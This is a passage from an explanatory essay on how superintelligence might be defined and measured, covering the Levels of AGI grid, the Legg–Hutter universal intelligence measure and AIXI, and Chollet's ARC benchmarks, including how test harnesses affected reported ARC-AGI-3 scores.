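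How much retrieval can contribute to superintelligence also depends on how the term is defined. IQ tests partly measure memory, so on a single scale like IQ, a system could score higher by remembering more without reasoning any better. If superintelligence instead means outperforming humans in almost every domain, a better memory helps only with the tasks that depend on it.

### The "Levels of AGI" grid

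Neither Good nor Bostrom gives a way to tell how close a system is to superintelligence. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework is meant to provide one, using a grid of performance against breadth. In *Position* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris (not the Morris of the memorisation study), Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions before proposing the framework. They chose to judge what a system can do rather than how it does it, to leave out physical tasks, and to count tasks a system could perform even if nobody has used it for them.

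| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
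| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaFold | None (this would be artificial superintelligence) |

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question. For example, a system's English writing is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. To earn a level in the general column, a system must reach the standard on most cognitive tasks, and it may do better on some. Morris and colleagues rated the language models of September 2023 "Competent" at short essays and simple programming but only "Emerging" at most things, including mathematics and tasks involving factuality, even though people often admired these models for how much they knew.

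Level 5 is easier to reach than Bostrom's superintelligence in one respect, because a system must beat every human but need not do so by a large margin. The general column explicitly includes learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. A database that is right about everything it contains can do neither, so the grid excludes pure retrieval more clearly than Bostrom's sentence does.

*Levels of AGI* describes its placements as rough. It rates Watson "Competent", alongside Siri, despite Watson's win at *Jeopardy!*. The rating may refer to IBM's later commercial products, or to a wider task than the quiz. Either way, a system's level depends on how one describes its task.

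More seriously, the grid came without a test. Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks make up the general column or what share of them a system must pass, although they expected the share to be very high and probably below 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of rival AGI definitions, credits the grid with making generality explicit but finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail. It also notes that the levels have no fixed revision procedure and that the choice of benchmarks remains tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework. That laboratory has an obvious interest in where the boundaries fall, because it would be grading its own products.

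Another complaint is that the original grid classifies every system as either narrow or general, with nothing in between. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify AI systems, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made this criticism and proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. Their paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), still uses the original grid to rate the systems of about 2024 as no more than "Emerging AGI".

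In March 2026 Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a plan for the missing test. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Memory is defined as the ability to store and retrieve information over time, so a system with perfect recall and nothing else would score high on memory and low on the other nine. Burnell and colleagues expect that a serious weakness in even one faculty would leave a system unable to do some things that most people can.

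Testers would give the same private tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Beating 99% of these adults at a medical task is much easier than beating 99% of doctors, so a high score on the new profile would not establish a high level on the 2023 grid, which uses a different comparison. Even if a system reached the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, Burnell and colleagues want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions, because no practical sample includes the full range of human ability.

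They also want to test each system together with its built-in tools. A model with a search tool could then score higher than the same model without one, and they acknowledge that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Testing with tools is reasonable for predicting what people can do with a product, but to find out whether the model can reason, testers would need to run it without the tool as well.

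The plan doesn't yet profile any real system, and the three profiles it shows are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues judge existing benchmarks insufficient, with large gaps in their coverage of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

### Where the four systems stand

The web search engine doesn't meet Bostrom's definition because it performs only one task, even though it covers many subjects. Morris and colleagues cite search engines as an example of a tool that helps with part of a job while a person stays in control. The chess engine greatly outperforms the best humans, but only at chess. Morris and colleagues place Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, in the "Superhuman" row of their grid, on the narrow side.

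GPT-5 has the breadth that both of these lack, but it isn't good enough to count as superintelligent. Six months after its release, even the best model scored on Humanity's Last Exam little more than half of what human experts score in their own fields, so GPT-5 was well below specialists on academic questions. Few typical adults could answer any of these questions, so if "humans" meant typical adults, GPT-5 would have a fair claim to superintelligence in many academic subjects. This is another reason to think Bostrom meant the best humans.

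GPT-6 Astra comes closer. OpenAI reports a near-perfect score on research-level mathematics problems, which suggests that Astra can compete with the best people in at least one demanding field. Simple lookup is unlikely to explain the score, given how hard the problems are. But to meet the definition, Astra would need similar results in virtually every other field, including the scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills that Bostrom named in 1998. General wisdom may be the hardest of these to assess, since there is no accepted way to rank even people by it. Astra's level on the grid is also uncertain. It is probably at least "Competent" at most tasks that people do at a computer, but confirming this would take the broad test that Google DeepMind is still building.

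## Legg and Hutter: a formula for general intelligence, and its use to define superintelligence

Bostrom's definition and the "Levels of AGI" grid both require someone to decide which domains count and how much each one matters. In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition that needs no list of domains. It adds up an agent's success at every task a computer could generate, giving simpler tasks more weight. Google DeepMind researchers, including Legg and Hutter, now use this measure to describe human-level AI and superintelligence as points on one scale.

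### From seventy definitions to one sentence

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered about 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and found three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

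Some of the 70 definitions don't fit this very well. In 1921 the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon defined intelligence as the capacity for knowledge plus the knowledge a person has, which is close to the everyday idea of a machine that knows everything. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, object that a library or the internet might then be intelligent. In their view an agent must also be able to use what it knows, and information that has no effective use is just data. Knowledge helps under their definition only as far as it improves results.

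Legg and Hutter treat reasoning and planning as abilities that help an agent succeed, and they don't require any particular one. They look for intelligence in how quickly an agent learns and adapts, because someone who solves a hard problem immediately may have met it before, and someone with unlimited time may solve it by trying everything. This kind of intelligence is closer to Cattell's fluid ability than to his crystallised ability.

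### The formula

To make the sentence precise, Legg and Hutter use the standard set-up of reinforcement learning, in which an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, sees the result, and receives a dollar if it was right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are heavily biased towards heads, a good agent will notice after a while and start guessing two. The agent learns its goal from the reward, much as a dog does from treats, so it doesn't need to understand language.

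The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- **π** (pi) is the agent, or more exactly its rule for choosing an action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** (mu) is an environment, including its rule for giving rewards.
- **Σ** (sigma) means a sum, here over every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
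- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- **Υ** (upsilon) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

Complexity in this sense is different from size. A short program with a loop can print a string of a trillion zeros, but a typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself.

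There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, which they justify by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but gives 58 next. 10 is the correct answer on an intelligence test, and an agent that generally bets on simple patterns will do better under Legg and Hutter's weights.

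*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force, because Occam's razor is a rule for choosing between explanations, and it doesn't obviously follow that success in simple worlds should count for more when measuring intelligence. Any weights over an infinite list must eventually become tiny to have a finite sum, but they don't have to halve with each additional bit.

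### A worked example

Suppose there are only three environments, games A, B and C, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Real games need much longer programs, but small numbers make the sums easier. A lookup agent has a stored list of perfect moves for game A and nothing useful for the others. A learner has no stored moves and loses some reward in every game while it works out how to play.

| Game | Lookup agent's reward | Learner's reward | Complexity | Weight |
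|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 2 bits | 1/4 |
| B | 0 | 0.7 | 3 bits | 1/8 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 5 bits | 1/32 |

The lookup agent's total is 1 × 1/4 = 0.25. The learner's total is 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.7 × 1/8 + 0.6 × 1/32, or about 0.306, so the learner is more intelligent by this measure, even though it plays game A worse.

Now suppose the complexities are 1, 4 and 5 bits, so the weights are 1/2, 1/16 and 1/32. The lookup agent gets 0.5 and the learner about 0.463, so the lookup agent is now ahead, although both agents play exactly as before.

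### The choice of reference machine

Complexities can change in this way because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. If game A were chess, a language with a built-in chess command could describe it in a few bits, while another might need pages of code. In the theory, a "reference machine" fixes the language. This is a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program.

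Switching machines changes each complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the machines. But this limit is loose. In the worked example, changing two complexities by one bit each reversed the ranking. Even a very short translator of 100 bits would allow a weight to change by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple.

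Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how bad the problem can get. They describe an environment in which the first action decides everything, as if the agent had to choose between a button that leads to the maximum reward forever and one that leads to no reward ever. On a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, any agent that presses the good button first scores above 0.999, and any agent that presses the other scores below 0.001, however capable it is otherwise. Such a machine needn't be very different from an ordinary one, since it only has to make the programs for all other environments about ten bits longer.

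More generally, they proved that for any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, some reference machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

Leike and Hutter call reference machines built around two buttons unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural one would be. They discuss Markus Müller's attempt to find a stable way to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another. He found that none exists. One could instead require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, somebody would still have to choose the standard.

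The formula therefore replaces a list of domains with the choice of a programming language. This is probably an improvement, because there is only one choice to make and it is explicit. With most ordinary languages, a broad learner would presumably score higher than an agent that can play only one game. But when two agents are broad in different ways, there may be no fact about which is more intelligent until someone chooses a language.

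### AIXI, the theoretical upper limit

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had designed before he and Legg published the formula. The name combines "AI" with the Greek letter ξ (xi). AIXI repeats three steps:

1. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, starting with the weights 2^(−K(μ)).
2. After each observation and reward, it updates these weights by Bayes' rule, so hypotheses that predicted badly lose weight to those that predicted well.
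3. It considers every possible course of future actions and results, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

For example, after seeing 2, 4, 6, 8, AIXI would predict 10 as the next number but still give 58 a small probability. It also experiments when it expects what it learns to bring enough reward later.

AIXI, the most intelligent agent in this theory, starts with no facts about its world. It has only a way to weigh hypotheses and a way to act on them, which makes it almost the opposite of a machine that knows everything.

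But this also means that an agent with the right knowledge can beat AIXI in a particular environment, even though AIXI has the best weighted average over all environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of Google's self-driving system, which would be much safer than AIXI on a real road because it starts with a good deal of knowledge about roads, but would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing human senses.

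AIXI also depends on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter show that a bad choice of machine can make AIXI start out almost certain that any departure from some fixed routine leads to zero reward forever. As long as the routine yields enough reward, AIXI never departs from it, and because an agent observes only the results of the actions it takes, AIXI never gets evidence that the belief is false. A system that only predicts is much less vulnerable, because it receives the right answer after every guess and can correct itself.

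### Why nobody can compute the score

Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score. Finding an environment's complexity would require ruling out every program shorter than the best one found so far. Some of these programs may run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones will eventually stop. The score is also a sum over infinitely many environments.

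Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score by generating random programs, using each as an environment, and weighting the results by program length. They also suggest replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure that accounts for running time. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test already used such a measure for letter sequences like "a, d, g, j", which continues with "m". But test-takers only supply the missing letter, so the C-Test doesn't measure how well they choose actions and learn from the results. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness worked on a more direct estimate. They note that a practical test is difficult to build because the measure is computable only asymptotically.

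### Could a lookup table be superintelligent?

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a convincing conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table. Many people feel that this machine wouldn't be intelligent. Legg and Hutter's definition ignores how an agent works inside, so they would call a lookup table highly intelligent if it did well enough in a wide enough range of environments.

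Leike and Hutter proved that such a table exists, at least as a mathematical object. They use a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less. If *k* is large enough, a table that lists AIXI's action for every possible history of the first *k* steps can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. The agent can do anything after those steps, because the remaining rewards hardly matter.

The definition therefore doesn't exclude retrieval in principle, but no retrieval system that anyone could build would get a high score this way. If an environment can send ten signals at each step, there are 10^100 possible histories after 100 steps, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Somebody would also have to work out the right action for each history before storing it, so the reasoning would still be done, only earlier. The lookup agent in the worked example is more like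 real retrieval systems, which have good answers for the cases somebody prepared and none for the rest.

### AGI, superintelligence and universal AI on one scale

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, uses the Legg–Hutter measure as the background for three informal definitions.

| Point on the scale | What the system can do |
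|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Performs about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity |
| Universal AI | Gets the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, as AIXI does |

Real systems can approach universal AI but never reach it, because AIXI isn't computable. Genewein and colleagues need only the idea of a continuum on which superintelligence is well above AGI, so they can avoid drawing exact boundaries. They don't calculate scores for either, and they say they don't mean the measure literally.

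This modest use of the formula avoids having to compute anything, but it doesn't settle which tasks matter. For readers who find "all computable tasks" too broad, Genewein and colleagues suggest restricting the measure to tasks of "current and future human interest". That is very close to Bostrom's "domains of interest", and it again raises the question of whose interest counts.

They compare superintelligence with organisations because it is hard to say what counts as one AI system. A single superintelligence might run as millions of copies at once, as language models already do, so it is unclear whether to compare it with one person or a crowd. They choose the crowd, so a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and should take perhaps a tenth of the time. With 20,000 experts, this would mean doing better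 in one year than people could in 200,000 person-years.

The experts in this comparison have only the technology of 2010. Otherwise they might build a superintelligence to solve the problem, and then no machine could count as better than people.

This standard is much higher than Bostrom's main definition, which doesn't require a system to beat organisations, though his collective superintelligence also had to outperform every existing system. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system at the level of a human expert in nearly everything would arguably also be a kind of superintelligence, between their AGI and their ASI. Two people who agree completely about what a machine can do could therefore disagree about whether superintelligence has arrived or is still far away.

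### The advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with more computing power:

- **Input and output speed.** Language models can already take in several books in seconds.
- **Processing speed.** Faster computers can speed up each step of thinking, and more of them can explore more possibilities at once.
- **Memory.** An AI system can have far more working memory than a person, and can memorise far more.
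- **Independence from particular hardware.** A system can move to a better computer, perhaps even while it is running.
- **Exact copying.** A copy can include everything that the original has learned, and its owner can store it, pause it or restart it.
- **Sharing experience.** Copies can exchange recordings of what happened to them, or even the adjustments to their weights that they learned from it.

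Only the memory advantage is mainly about retrieval. Genewein and colleagues write that today's systems have already shown they can memorise large parts of the internet. That seems too strong if they mean word for word, given the limited capacity Morris and colleagues measured in small models.

Copying AI systems and sharing what they learn probably matter more for outperforming organisations. A company can't copy a brilliant engineer, and she may need years to teach her colleagues what she knows. If one copy of an AI system learns a useful skill, the others could have it almost immediately. But they would also tend to share its mistakes, and Genewein and colleagues leave open how much near-identical models gain from working together.

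A large memory could even be a disadvantage. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by N. Lawrence that people form abstractions because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine that can send and receive far more might have less need for abstractions. The memorisation experiments of Morris and colleagues partly fit this idea, since the models relied more on reusable patterns once they ran out of room for details. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human text seems to give models many human abstractions, but are unsure whether this is enough.

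They also say a superintelligence wouldn't know everything. It could measure the world only with limited precision, it would have to wait for the results of experiments it couldn't simulate, and some mathematical questions have no answer that any computer could find.

### Where the four systems stand

A web search engine would get a very low score on the Legg–Hutter measure. It follows much the same procedure whatever the goal, and doesn't try different actions to see which brings more reward. Its huge index would help only in environments where returning a web page happened to bring reward.

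Legg and Hutter say that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has very low universal intelligence. This is because chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue would do badly in almost all the others. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would need its programmers to adapt it.

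Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has earned the best rewards after each observation. It takes the action that looks best nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. This learner would be hopeless at chess and does much less reasoning than Deep Blue, but it can pick up simple regularities in a great many environments. So neither reasoning nor retrieval in itself raises an agent's score on the measure.

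GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra almost certainly score far above both engines, because they can take on unfamiliar tasks and change their approach in response to feedback. The gap between the two models is harder to estimate. Most computable environments have nothing to do with Earth, so knowing its history, languages and law would help little. Astra's results in mathematics suggest that it reasons better than GPT-5, but nobody has an exact score for either model.

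Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with the procedure that produced GPT-5. A fair comparison with the finished model would first give AIXI the same training data. In their view, training a large model to predict text can count as a limited version of AIXI's second step, and adding search and planning would supply something like the third. They call the case for reaching superintelligence this way incomplete and inconclusive.

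On their informal scale, neither GPT-5 nor Astra seems to be a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues consider current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough for AGI, with weaknesses in continual learning, very long tasks and reliable planning. They also cite impressive successes, including an AI-constructed proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations. Such a result might match what a whole research field could do in ten years, but a superintelligence would have to do as much in virtually every field.

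## Chollet's ARC puzzles: intelligence as learning from few examples

Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent the same whether it learned how to get a reward or had the right moves stored from the start. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed a measure that separates these two cases. He argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system turns knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that are new to it. He also published a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to test this in people and machines.

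### How to buy skill

Chollet says developers can make a system as skilled as they like at a known task without making it any more intelligent. They can build in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's programmers did for chess, or add training data. He imagines a program that stores many situations from a video game, each with a suitable action. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and copies its action. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game well just by looking up actions.

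OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, is an example of skill gained from large amounts of data. It beat top human players after training on 45,000 years' worth of play. But within days of its release to the public, players below champion level found strategies that reliably beat it. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Skill, like knowledge, is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, but a chess program need not be. Chollet credits the intelligence to the engineers who worked out how to write the program, and he thinks the program is no more intelligent than the paper a proof is written on.

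This is also Chollet's reply to people who complain that critics stop saying a task requires intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. He thinks skill at one task was never enough to show intelligence, and only seemed to be because people have to learn their skills.

### The measure in simplified form

Chollet's measure takes an average over many tasks. Leaving out some weights, a system's score on each task is:

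skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

- **Skill** is how well the system performs once it has finished learning.
- **Priors** are what the system knows about the task at the start, as a share of the shortest program that solves it. Irrelevant knowledge doesn't count.
- **Experience** is the relevant new information that the system receives while learning, in the same units.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of the solution still missing from both the system's starting knowledge and the simplest program that handles the training examples.

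Suppose two systems each start with a fifth of the solution to a task and reach a skill of 0.9. The first needs three examples, each supplying another tenth of the solution. It then has half the solution and must generalise to supply the rest.

The second system needs a million examples. Chollet doesn't count examples from which a system has nothing left to learn, but he counts information again if the system failed to absorb it the first time. Even if only 100 of the million examples count, and each counts as a tenth, the second system's experience comes to 10.

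| System | Skill | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from three examples | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Learns from a million examples | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.04 |
| Has the solution stored | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first system scores about twenty times as high as the second, although a test of skill would rank them equal. The real gap would probably be wider, because a million examples also make the test less surprising and therefore less difficult. Pure retrieval scores zero, however good the answers are, because a system that starts with the whole solution has nothing to generalise.

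Nobody can calculate these scores exactly because, like Legg and Hutter's, they depend on Kolmogorov complexity. But Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible agents. He thinks intelligence is always specific to some range of tasks, even in people, who are good at finding their way in two dimensions but effectively helpless in four. He would measure AI on tasks that matter to people, and he allows that a system could exceed human intelligence by generalising better or by covering a wider range of tasks. He doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to it.

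### What an ARC puzzle looks like

An ARC puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. In one puzzle, the grid contains several shapes, and the answer is the shape that appears most often. In another, a diagonal line continues across the grid and bounces off a red obstacle. The solver has to choose the size of the answer grid and get every square right.

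Recalling facts doesn't help, because each puzzle has a new rule. The puzzles contain no words or pictures of real things. They require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which children have very early in life. This includes knowing that objects persist, that one thing can be inside another, and how to count to about ten. In the first puzzle, a solver might guess that the answer is the largest shape, find that this fails for the second pair of grids, and try another rule. This is close to what Nwadike and colleagues mean by reasoning, since each result affects what to try next.

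Very small networks can do surprisingly well. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 7 million parameters that got 45% on the original puzzles without any pre-training. Another had only 76,000 parameters, started from random weights on every puzzle, and got 20%. Neither network could hold much general knowledge or do much besides these puzzles, so a moderate score doesn't require world knowledge or general intelligence.

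### From grids to games

Progress on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, was slow for years. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best score rose from 20% in 2020 to about 34% in early 2024, while developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold. Scores then jumped when systems began to adapt to each puzzle, either by training further on its examples or by searching through possible solutions. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88% at $20,000.

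ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles usually combine several rules. In one, the solver must crop the grid to a frame, resize the coloured shapes, and fit each into a hole of the same shape. The released version of o3 got 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at its medium setting but only 3% on ARC-AGI-2, where Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by experimenting and then apply that knowledge in later levels. The designers also tried to make every game new. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), they considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least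 50% shorter than two separate programs.

The foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, scores each level by dividing the number of actions a typical successful human needed by the number the AI used, then squaring the result. If a person needs 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. This scoring is closer to Chollet's definition than the earlier versions were, because it measures how much experience of a game the system needs before it can play well. Chollet suggested an interactive test of this kind in 2019.

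| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner | 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Early 2024 | Best system | about 34% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Late 2024 | Competition winner | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Late 2024 | OpenAI o3 preview | 76% and 88% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI o3 (medium) | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Competition winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Google Gemini 3 Pro | 31%, or 54% with added software |
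| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% and 99.9% |

The usual statement that people can solve 100% of the tasks simplifies the human baselines. Two people tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and scored 97% and 98%. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public, but only about two-thirds of all attempts at a test grid succeeded. For ARC-AGI-3, ten people tried each game, and the designers kept a game if at least two of them finished every level.

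A typical person therefore scores below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### Two scores for Astra on the same day

Astra's two scores come from running the same model on the same private games with different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes each picture of the game to the model and sends back its action. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. Testing with the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

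OpenAI had complained in July about the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the game record when it grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI was testing, therefore had to work out the game again at every turn from its past moves and brief notes. With the two memory settings OpenAI uses in its own products, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the complaint seems fair because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

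Memory affected Astra's scores more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning off, Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, far above its best score in the Standard one. In the Standard harness, it scored higher with reasoning off (35.2%) than at the low setting (17.5%), perhaps because it put more of its thinking into the notes, which the harness kept.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, since Sol got that score in the Standard harness. The right figure to compare is Astra's 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score. But the headline overstates the harness's effect. Sol had very similar memory settings in OpenAI's own test and scored only 38.3% on public games, which are easier than the private ones. Most of Astra's lead over Sol must therefore come from the model.

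The gap between Astra's two scores also doesn't mean that the Provider Adapter included help with playing the games, though some harnesses do. In early tests, one that researchers had built around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation has even released a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. In Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a software vendor claims that score for Claude Opus 5, which got 30.16% in official testing. Harnesses like these are a reason for caution about that claim. If the score comes from the public games, it is weak evidence of how the system would handle new ones.

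Astra's score in the Standard harness is better for comparing it with other companies' models, because they all get the same conditions. The Provider Adapter score seems more relevant to Chollet's question of how well a complete system learns, since a system that can't retain its earlier reasoning can't learn much from experience. At its highest reasoning setting in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could solve the games, and it acknowledges that this didn't happen.

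### Search, training and the limits of the test

Chollet designed ARC to measure fluid intelligence, but he admitted in 2019 that nobody had shown it does. Psychologists validate an intelligence test by checking whether its scores predict success at other things, and ARC had no such evidence for people or machines. Researchers could gather some by comparing ARC with other tests of fluid ability, such as the abstract proofs in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026). If both measure the same ability, systems should rank similarly on them. Chollet was also unsure whether the puzzles captured core knowledge correctly, since psychologists still disagree about what it includes.

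A more practical problem is that systems can solve many of the puzzles by brute force. The 2020 winner tried enormous numbers of combinations of simple operations that its author had written by hand, such as moving or recolouring shapes. It solved only 20% of the private puzzles, but that year's entries, which mostly used similar methods, together solved 49%. Chollet's formula doesn't penalise this directly because it has no term for computing power, though he suggested that others could add one. Without it, a system that uses $20,000 of computing on a puzzle is rated as intelligent as one that uses a cent's worth, if they have the same priors, experience and skill.

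ARC-AGI-3 makes blind search much less useful. The designers accepted a level only if random play would solve it no more than once in 10,000 tries, and squaring the score heavily penalises wasted actions. In a 2025 preview competition, a small network that learned which actions changed the picture came first with 12.58%, on only three hidden games. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes that more than 1,200 people played the preview games and won most of them.

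Targeted training is harder to rule out. Developers can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions by program, and train on the successful reasoning. The resulting skill would come from large amounts of training data, even if the model had never seen the test puzzles. The foundation believes something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, intentionally or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code, referring to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt had given it only numbers and hadn't mentioned ARC.

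The foundation responded by making the private ARC-AGI-3 games different from the 25 public ones. But the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only the actions a system takes in the game. If OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games, Chollet's full measure would count what Astra learned from them as part of its priors and give it a lower score. ARC Prize doesn't report how much of this practice Astra had. Astra's general knowledge wouldn't lower its score, because knowing history or chemistry doesn't supply any part of the solution to these games.

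Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a system is AGI, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The foundation says it made this clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3, and that it doesn't claim Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Few real jobs are like this. A new manager, for example, may have to decide what the goal should be, and may not find out for years whether the decision was right.

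In 2019 Chollet was more hopeful. He suggested that a machine with human-level results on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, though he called this highly speculative. Systems later scored high on ARC-AGI-1 without that ability, which is partly why the foundation kept making new versions. Changing the test is consistent with his definition of intelligence, even if it may look like moving the goalposts. Once developers have had time to prepare for a fixed test, it becomes a known task, and good results can come from that preparation rather than from an ability to learn new tasks.

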